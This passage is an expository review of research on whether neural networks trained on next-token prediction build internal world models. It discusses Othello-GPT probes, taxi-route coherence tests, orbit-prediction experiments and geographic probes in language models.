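The experiments with variants change the rules, but Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, kept them and replaced one move in a game with an illegal one. They tested whether they could detect the illegal move from the network's activations after the sixth layer. The move could be on an occupied square, on an empty square where it enclosed no discs, or on a square that was legal only for the other player.

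A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares. This is odd if the network uses a board, because an occupied square is the easiest violation to see on a diagram. But no training game contains such a move, so the network never needed to detect it.

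Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without training a classifier on examples of them. They measured how far the activations moved from each turn to the next, and found that the steps tend to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on their measure than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, or 75% when they measured the steps in the features of one sparse autoencoder, compared with 50% by chance. The method worked best for moves that enclose nothing (76%), possibly because these moves flip no discs and so change less of the board.

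These results are weaker evidence about rules than the probes' accuracy suggests. The network gave illegal moves almost no probability, so a probe might partly detect that the input was unexpected rather than illegal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and leave later work to test whether edits in these directions would make the network play illegal moves.

The network also played both sides of 1,000 games, with each move drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigned. In 885 games every move was legal. That amounts to an error rate of roughly 0.2% per move, compared with 0.01% for the network's top choice. The rate is higher because random draws sometimes pick a move with a very low probability.

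### Are local rules an alternative to a world model?

Melanie Mitchell thinks the heuristics count against calling this a world model in the fuller sense. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she recalls that she and her collaborators tried to disprove the results of Nanda and colleagues, and failed. She accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it. But her definition also requires a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and she compares a bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets quite well by adding circles to circles. A person who understands Othello could play it on a 10 by 10 board straight away, but a network with separate rules for A4, B4 and C4 would have no rules for the new squares.

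Lin and colleagues note that Othello-GPT, despite its 25 million parameters, occasionally makes an illegal move, which a short Othello program would never do. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, and that a large network can store more rules instead.

The opposite answer is that the rules explain how the network builds its model of the board. The rule about A4 uses moves to add information about who owns three squares, and the detector for F2 uses the owners of squares to add information about a move. This is the kind of modularity Nanda had expected from a world model, with many early circuits computing one board and many later circuits using it. The heuristic "if D3 was the last move and D2 is empty, avoid D6" instead goes from the history to a prediction without computing the board.

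A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues adds that even a tidy algorithm looks like many local checks when it runs in parallel. A program might find legal moves with a few nested loops, which the processor carries out as a series of small comparisons. If all the comparisons happened at once, the loops would no longer be visible. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. One sentence about enclosed lines generates all 1,036 patterns for choosing moves. The case for a short description of how the model updates the board is much weaker, because the only update rule known in detail doesn't carry over to other squares.

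The heuristics are no objection on the modest definition, because a network can represent the present state however inelegantly it computed that state. They are a serious objection on Mitchell's definition, though the evidence for them is weakest for the rules for flipping discs, where it matters most. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "world model" means, but two predictions could settle the rest.

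One test is to look at positions where the network has the owner of a disc wrong and that disc affects which moves are legal. If the network chooses moves from its internal board, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the mistaken board. If it uses separate rules that lead from the history to the moves, its predictions should often be right anyway. Results from late in the game suggest that its predictions there are often right despite a mistaken board, while the successful edits suggest that they follow the board in most other positions. But an edit imposes an error on several layers, so the network's own errors would be a fairer test.

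The other prediction concerns lines along which the network has never seen a capture. Li and colleagues removed one opening, but the same lines come up in other games. A harder test would remove every game in which someone captures discs down column 4 from A4, and then present such a capture. A network with a general rule for flipping should update the column correctly, while one that learned each line separately should fail there but still handle the neighbouring columns. This would test the same ability as Mitchell's larger board without requiring tokens for new squares. A failure would show that the network had learned the transition function piece by piece, but not that it lacks an internal board.

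## Can a model predict well without a coherent world model?

Nearly all the tests of Othello-GPT described so far involved looking inside the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged networks only by their outputs. They defined a world model as a set of states plus a transition function, and counted a network as having one if its outputs fit that model. They reasoned that such a network should respond in the same way to two histories that lead to the same situation, and differently to two that don't. By this standard, they found networks that almost always predict a legal next step but have no coherent world model.

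### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a finite set of tokens, in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. Tokens that break the rules lead to a "reject" state, which the machine can never leave. Othello fits this description. So does a taxi ride, if the state combines the taxi's current corner with its destination, and the tokens are compass directions plus an "end" token that is valid only at the destination.

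A network recovers the automaton if, after every valid history, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others. Networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a network as able to generate a continuation only if it gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network has recovered the automaton that defines the valid sequences if it is always exactly right about which next tokens are valid. Being right nearly always is much weaker evidence of this. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, yet it contains no information about the state of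 the board.

A stricter test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. Under the theorem, two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. In the smallest automaton that fits a language, equivalent histories lead to the same state. For any two different states, some continuation is valid from only one of them. That continuation may be several tokens long, so a test of only the next token can miss the difference.

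Suppose a taxi has to reach a corner two blocks east and two blocks north of its starting point, in a grid of two-way streets. The routes "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to corner X, so the same continuations must be valid after both. The route "east, east, north" leads to Y, one block east of X and one block south of the destination.

| Continuation | From X | From Y |
|---|---|---|
| north | valid | valid |
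| north, end | invalid | valid |
| north, east, end | valid | invalid |

Suppose a network accepts "north, east, end" after the first route to X. After the second route it also accepts "north", but then gives "east" a probability of only 0.3%. This is a compression error, because the network treats two routes to the same corner differently. Its most probable next turn may still be legal after both routes. If the network accepts "north, end" at both X and Y, it makes a distinction error. Testing "north" alone can't reveal this error, because that turn is valid from both corners.

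Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not from another the Myhill–Nerode boundary. Let *W*(*q*) be the continuations that are valid from state *q*, and *M*(*s*) those that the network accepts after history *s*. For histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂, let *B*ᵂ be the shortest continuations in *W*(*q*₁) but not in *W*(*q*₂), and *B*ᴹ the shortest in *M*(*s*₁) but not in *M*(*s*₂). Then

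distinction recall = share of *B*ᵂ that is in *M*(*s*₁) but not in *M*(*s*₂)

distinction precision = share of *B*ᴹ that is in *W*(*q*₁) but not in *W*(*q*₂)

When both histories lead to the same state, *B*ᵂ is empty, so any continuation in *B*ᴹ is an error. Each such pair scores 1 if the network does not distinguish the two histories and 0 if it does, and compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

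### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started with records of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The records give only pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths, the second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained 91 million random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set, with every sequence listing the origin, the destination and then the turns.

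Given origins and destinations they hadn't seen together, the networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The next-turn column below gives the share of top predictions that were legal, and the probe column shows how accurately a linear probe identified the current intersection.

| Training data | Next turn | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
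|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks almost always distinguished different states, but for half the states it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. The same network scored 100% on this second test, called compression, when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token after each route.

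The compression measure is strict because they sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch made the pair fail. If every continuation had the same chance of a mismatch, a 2.3% chance would be enough for half of all pairs to fail, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. But they report that the number of samples makes little difference, which suggests that mismatches are common for some pairs and very rare for others.

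Low scores are harder to interpret for the networks trained on shortest paths. Their training data rarely include a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so a network that predicted the data perfectly would give such turns almost no probability. The distinction measure would count this as failing to accept valid continuations. The rarity of these turns can't fully explain the compression errors, because the shortest route from a corner to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached that corner.

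To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each network's rides between 6,400 random pairs of points. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a ride included an illegal turn, it added the imaginary street that made the most later turns legal. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled "northwest" that left a corner facing east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they added random errors to valid rides at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in individual turns.

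They also tested how the networks handled detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one. The network trained on shortest paths completed 99% of rides when no turns were replaced, 69% when 1% were, and 8% when 10% were. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when half the turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were. That 74% fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

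### The two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to the original Othello networks of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. In Othello, compression means that a network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
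| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games also finished at least 96% of its games legally, however often its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on championship games finished only 5% of its games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced at random.

This strongly supports the claim that the network trained on random games has a world model, and it doesn't depend on any probe. Whatever local rules the network uses, together they make it behave almost exactly like a program that keeps a board. But the result doesn't apply to the other network, although both appear in the same paper under the same name.

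The two-layer probes had already misclassified several times as many squares in the championship network as in the other, so Vafa and colleagues are not quite right that earlier measures showed the two networks performing similarly. The new measures make the difference much more obvious. A compression score of zero is still surprising for a network whose top prediction is legal about 95% of the time. This may be partly because the order of moves in a real game carries information about the players. A network could reasonably predict different moves for an expert and a weaker player who have reached the same board, and the measure would count this as an error.

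*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the contrast to the training data, arguing that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as the data require. Random games and random walks expose a network to many situations that good players and sensible drivers avoid. This explanation is plausible, but the random datasets were also far larger, so these experiments don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

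Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. They gave each model pairs of sets of statements, where both sets allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked after each set whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement, but it answered consistently on only 21% of the pairs. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. All eight models are long out of date, so these figures don't show how current models would perform.

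*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, which it calls soundness. A network is sound if it chooses a valid token after every valid history that can be continued. A single invalid choice after such a history disproves soundness. The criterion doesn't penalise a network for ignoring legal but foolish moves, so it is fairer to networks trained on expert play. It is also weaker, because a network could be sound without treating equivalent histories alike.

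### A good map and a lost driver

An illegal turn can occur because the network's map is wrong or because the network has lost track of its position on a correct map. The drawing algorithm doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it draws every mistake as a street. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the large network trained on random walks and concluded that its map is highly accurate.

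For each intersection, they computed a direction in the activations by averaging the activations there and subtracting the overall average. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position, as Li and colleagues had done with discs. In 200 test scenes, the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position 93% of the time after this edit, 8% of the time after edits with random intersections, and never without an edit.

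They also tested whether the network represents how streets connect intersections. They inserted an intersection into the activations, gave the network a turn direction, and checked which intersection's signal grew most afterwards. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The test goes further than the original Othello edits because it checks whether the network applies something like a transition function to an edited state.

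The network navigates using both a map and what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", a representation of the direction from the current corner to the destination. Removing the compass left the network's turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the way the network stores positions. The network must represent more than 4,500 intersections with vectors of only 1,600 numbers, so the intersections' directions overlap, and a signal for one partly activates others. This usually does little harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that suits the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. Illegal turns arise when the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection dominates. This happens mostly late in a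 ride that is still far from its destination. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the steps in the rides used to draw the map.

The compression errors also seem to come from difficult rides. For 146 pairs of routes that led to the same corner, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but they could still read the corner in 99.8% of cases.

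The same network can pass a probe test, which checks whether the position is readable at a given moment, and fail a coherence test, which checks whether the network keeps using that position correctly over a long continuation. A single lapse is enough to fail the coherence test. The route must still influence the network, though, or it would have treated both histories alike. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, compression rose only from 0.524 to 0.691, so about two thirds of the shortfall remained.

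Their defence applies only to the networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest paths, they could read the position with at least 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, and a probe for the next intersection was right for 23.5% of turns, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict on that network stands. Vafa and colleagues' own probe was 91% accurate, but that figure is an average over the steps of test rides, so it could be high even if the probe failed at many rarely visited intersections.

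### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

People use a world model for more than one task. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, predicts orbits but also gives the forces on a planet, which nobody can read directly from a list of positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks generalise when they learn a new task from a few examples. They call their method an inductive-bias probe, though it is quite unlike the probes described earlier. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when the data allow several.

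In Othello, the method works as follows. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a trained network to predict the labels from 100 lists of moves. They then look at its predictions for other lists, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, two lists that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, while lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. If *m* is the fine-tuned network and φ(*x*) is the state after input *x*, the two measures are

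R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

They rescale both so that 0 corresponds to an uninformative model and 1 to a perfect score.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the positions of their planets. Its predictions were very accurate, with a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. They then fine-tuned it on quantities calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

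They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which according to Newton is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple predictor with access to the true state gave the correct law in all five. The strange formulas don't show that the network contains five strange laws, because such a program returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. They do show that learning to predict orbits hadn't prepared the network to predict forces.

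Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without mentioning that these were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appears many times in the models' training data, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise that it applied. The models date from 2025, and newer ones might do much better.

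The Othello results are more ambiguous than the paper suggests. On its inductive-bias tests, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello made the network worse. But when both networks learned to predict which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. That advantage is hard to explain unless the trained network had learned something reusable about the board. The inductive-bias scores also come only from openings of at most ten moves.

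The trained transformer was especially likely to give different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it recovers only enough of the board to find the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of corners in the taxi network, but each corner was still readable, so this grouping doesn't prove that the individual states are missing.

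### Did the test damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning may destroy what the test is supposed to measure, because it changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning had changed the network's deeper layers, so that it relied on constant quantities such as mass and discarded changing ones such as distance and speed. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, they recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance. They report correlations above 0.90 for probes of this kind, compared with about 0.05 in the worst cases after fine-tuning.

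These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a linear probe can find information that the network doesn't use to predict orbits or learn a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Tokens start with random vectors, which contain no information about which intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the token vectors after training and found that a weighted sum of each vector's entries recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A network needs accurate positions to compute accurate distances and forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the positions in a more complicated form.

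Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions, their network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued along it, an approach like Kepler's. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead. Newton's laws give the next position from only the current and previous ones if the time step is short.

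Kepler's ellipses are a coherent model of a single planet's orbit, and they predict it as well as Newton's laws do. A network that had learned the ellipses perfectly would still fail a test for Newtonian forces. A failed test therefore shows that the network doesn't generalise according to the model the researchers had in mind, but the network might have learned a different one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires them to specify a world model in advance.

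### A table that plays perfectly

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have a different reason for rejecting outputs as the standard. A programmer could write a table that lists every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves and the resulting board. The table would predict perfectly, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They add that disputes about world models are about how systems work, not how accurate they are.

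The table would also get perfect scores for compression and distinction. When two orders of moves reach the same board, their entries would list the same continuations, because the programmer filled them in correctly. But the entries would be unconnected, so changing one would not affect the other.

A lookup table works for tic-tac-toe because players can fill all nine squares in only 9! = 362,880 orders. Othello and the rides through Manhattan have far too many possible histories for a table, so a network that scores well there on unfamiliar histories must be using something more compact, though that could still be a collection of local rules.

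The inductive-bias probe is less vulnerable to the objection. Adding a new label to one entry in the table doesn't label the entries for other move orders that reach the same board. A network that extends the label to those other move orders must have some connection between them.

| Test | What success establishes | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations carry the state in a readable form | The state may be there in another form |
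| Intervention | The network uses that information for the outputs tested | The edit may have missed the right direction |
| Compression and distinction | The outputs fit the states, for the histories and continuations sampled | The network may represent the state but use it unreliably |
| Inductive-bias probe | The network generalises new tasks by state | Fine-tuning may have done damage, or the network may have learned a different model |

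Which test matters most depends on what someone wants to do with the network. An accurate map in the taxi network's activations doesn't help a passenger if the network fails to find a route after a detour. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know whether the map is wrong or the network fails to track its current position on it. If the problem is tracking, more training on long rides to distant destinations might fix it.

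## What has been found in models trained on ordinary text?

Othello-GPT learned only from Othello games, where a few lines of code can compute the true board after any list of moves. The models behind chatbots learn from novels, news reports, manuals and arguments, where the state is much harder to define. Suppose a story says, "Anna put the key in the drawer. Ben took it to work." Nobody can write down the complete state behind these sentences, only fragments of it, such as where the key is. The rules are incomplete too, since Ben probably still has the key at noon but could have dropped it on the way. The story may also contain mistakes or lies, whereas the random Othello games contain no illegal moves.

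Tracking state also improves predictions less in general text than in Othello. Othello-GPT could use all its weights for one game, and it could hardly predict legal moves without tracking the discs. For a model of general text, tracking an object such as a key is one of countless skills that each improve its predictions a little. The Othello result therefore shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal state, but not how often it does so when tracking that state helps less.

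### Board games again

Chess is similar to Othello as a test case. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer to predict written records of real games one character at a time. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, and editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves accordingly. The network also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict the next move in a real game but isn't part of the position. Two games that reach the same position can therefore justify different predictions, because their earlier moves may suggest different levels of skill. The same might be true of championship Othello. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a benchmark of ten million games for testing whether models track the chessboard exactly.

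In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained two versions of each of seven existing language models on the Othello games that Kenneth Li and his colleagues had collected. One version started from scratch, and the other had already learned from ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were illegal moves.

| Model | 20,000 random games, from scratch | 20,000 random games, after text | All championship games, from scratch | All championship games, after text |
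|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Bart | 31.7 | 35.8 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| T5 | 28.7 | 36.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 34.4 | 30.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

With the full set of random games, every version's error rate fell below 0.1%. The error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two consecutive moves, which suggests that the usual one-move test is rather easy.

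Pretraining on text mostly made the models slightly worse at Othello. This is less surprising given that they saw only 60 words standing for squares, so there was little in the input to trigger anything they had read about the game. The experiment shows that many kinds of transformer can learn Othello, but it provides little evidence about what the models had learned from text.

Yuan and Søgaard claim in their abstract that the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy" in unsupervised grounding, which they explain as finding the right positions on a board without any supervision that links moves to the board. But the alignment scores they report compare one model with another. They learned a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to another's and measured how similar the mapped vectors were. In the unsupervised version, they learned the map without labels showing which activations belonged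 to the same point in a game. The similarities ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%.

A high score means that two networks arrange their activations alike, but both arrangements could differ from the board. The last layer's activations are converted directly into predictions, so two networks that predict similar moves should have similar activations there, however they arrived at those moves. The networks in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they still chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence considerably stronger than that of the earlier Othello studies. That claim is hard to accept, because the earlier studies compared activations with the true board and then edited those activations.

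### Situations described in words

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas came closer to ordinary language in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They used models first trained on general text and short texts about changing objects, such as beakers that are filled and emptied. As in Othello, the state depends on the order of events. Linear probes could read an object's current properties at different points in a text, and editing the activations changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways. Yuan and Søgaard describe the states in this study as only weakly encoded. Of the studies of language, this one is the most like the Othello experiments, though the models were small by today's standards and the artificial situations had few objects and possible changes.

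Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of where objects are. They gave sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations, to a small version of Llama 3.2. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but a probe could do this by detecting the word "above", which appears in the sentence.

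They also looked for geometric structure. If the model represents space, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and "above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". In the last layer they tested, the vector for "above and right" had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to that sum. This rose to 0.99 after they projected the vectors onto the few dimensions in which the relations varied most. "In front" and "behind" were nearly unrelated in the full activations (0.11, where 1 means exactly opposite) but nearly exact opposites after the projection. The projection may have removed irrelevant information, but it also left so few dimensions that the vectors had much less room to differ. A comparison with unrelated groups of words would have shown how much of this structure the projection creates by itself.

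Tehenan and colleagues then added the vector for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model named the intended direction in 446 of 600 cases. It always did so for "above", "below" and "left", but 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

This is a weaker test than editing a disc in Othello. Adding a vector for "above" may just make the word "above" more likely, whereas the vector for a white disc doesn't encode which moves follow from it. A comparable test in language would be to move the cup above the table and then ask about a spoon inside the cup. Tehenan and colleagues also studied only static arrangements and say movement is outside the scope of their work.

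### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from the Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, stored the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places they hadn't been trained on and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

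Knowing where a place is differs from knowing the position in a game. Paris is in the same place in every text, so the network can store its location in its weights and retrieve it when the name comes up. It never has to update the location as the text goes on, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out the colour of the disc on D4 afresh in every game. Even a perfect map of places therefore wouldn't show whether the network can track a changing state.

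Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out another problem. The network might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's average coordinates during its own training and produce a decent map that the network doesn't have. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location, which would be 50% for random guesses. In the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has a map of its own.

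Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on the models, but they changed single neurons rather than the represented location of a place. One neuron in the smallest model was active in proportion to the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed it at different values, the model predicted different decades for a famous song, a film and a book. Switching off another neuron made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. So the model uses some information about time and place. Nobody changed the activations to represent Paris as being in Spain and then checked whether the model changed its answers about the city's language, climate and nearest border.

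### The company that place names keep

A much simpler explanation for the map is that the names of nearby places appear in similar contexts. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the rough layout of cities from word statistics in 2009, and Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but considered the correlations fairly weak, and they didn't run the comparison on their own data.

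Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with static word vectors, which summarise which other words each word tends to occur with. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and the vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. He also tried entity vectors, which have a separate entry for each Wikipedia article and so don't confuse places that share a name. The table compares both kinds of vector with two language models on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. Its last column shows how well the predictions order places within the same country, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

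| Source of the vectors | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Order within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz also looked at which words a probe might be relying on. Names of places farther east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Together, words like these indicate roughly where a place is, even though they contain no coordinates.

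Knowing only each place's country and guessing that country's average coordinates would give an *R*² of 0.96 or more, which is higher than Llama-2's. Barenholtz concludes that the network's advantage over word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country, and that a successful probe can't by itself show whether a model has a map or only associations between words.

Garg's formula from the Othello work gives a sense of how much this matters. With the entity vectors as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the latitude probe on Llama-2 recovers

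*U* = (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.48

of the headroom, compared with about 0.93 for the board in Othello-GPT. With ordinary word vectors as the floor, it recovers about 0.79. The entity vectors are a demanding baseline, because they come with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, from which Gurnee and Tegmark took their places. A language model has to work out for itself which place a name refers to.

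Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same *R*² in the table, but Pythia's median error is half as large. In another analysis, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe could not predict coordinates overall, but its correlation with the order of places within countries was 0.55 for latitude, higher than the original probe's 0.35 on the same places. The correlation was still 0.46 after he also removed what the word vectors could predict. Llama-2 therefore has some local geography that these word vectors don't explain, though it is far from an accurate map.

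Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why word statistics produce maps at all. Let *P*ᵢ be how often word *i* occurs, and *P*ᵢⱼ how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other. For words such as months or places, they assume that

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ × *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

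where *C* is some function of the distance. In other words, how much more often than chance two months occur together depends only on how many months apart they are. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes real text well.

Simple methods for making word vectors choose them so that the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their entries) is close to log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ). For two months, the dot product must then depend only on the interval between them. Points on a circle have this property. If month number *t* has the vector (cos 30*t*°, sin 30*t*°), the dot product of months *t* and *s* is

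cos 30*t*° cos 30*s*° + sin 30*t*° sin 30*s*° = cos 30(*t* − *s*)°

Real word vectors have more entries, which add faster waves to this one. For places, the largest components are slow waves across the map, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates latitude or longitude. A linear probe will therefore find a map even though nobody has written down any coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns for months, years and American states in both word vectors and the activations of large language models.

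The circle of months survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on which months occur together, because many other words depend on the season. For example, "ski" still goes with December and "beach" with August. Their theory may also explain why the maps fail in a harder test. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of a probe's training data, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average, for both Llama-2 and word vectors. Karkada and colleagues describe the map as a curved sheet, and a probe that fits a flat map to four continents on such a sheet can easily go wrong on the fifth.

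Barenholtz and Karkada's group agree that word statistics contain much of the map, but they draw different conclusions. Karkada and colleagues say that the models develop "a form of perceptual grounding". They have a point, because names of nearby places occur together largely because of where the places are. These correlations reflect the process behind the text, so they aren't strictly surface statistics. A network that uses them has learned something about geography, but it may have done so only by counting which words occur together. If a readable map is enough to count as a world model, then a list of word vectors also contains a world model.

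Word vectors alone are a less plausible explanation for a probe's success when the state depends on the order of events. "Anna gave Ben the key" and "Ben gave Anna the key" contain the same words and so have the same average vector, but Ben ends up with the key in the first and Anna in the second. Any probe that correctly identifies who has the key in both cases must be using information the network computed from word order.

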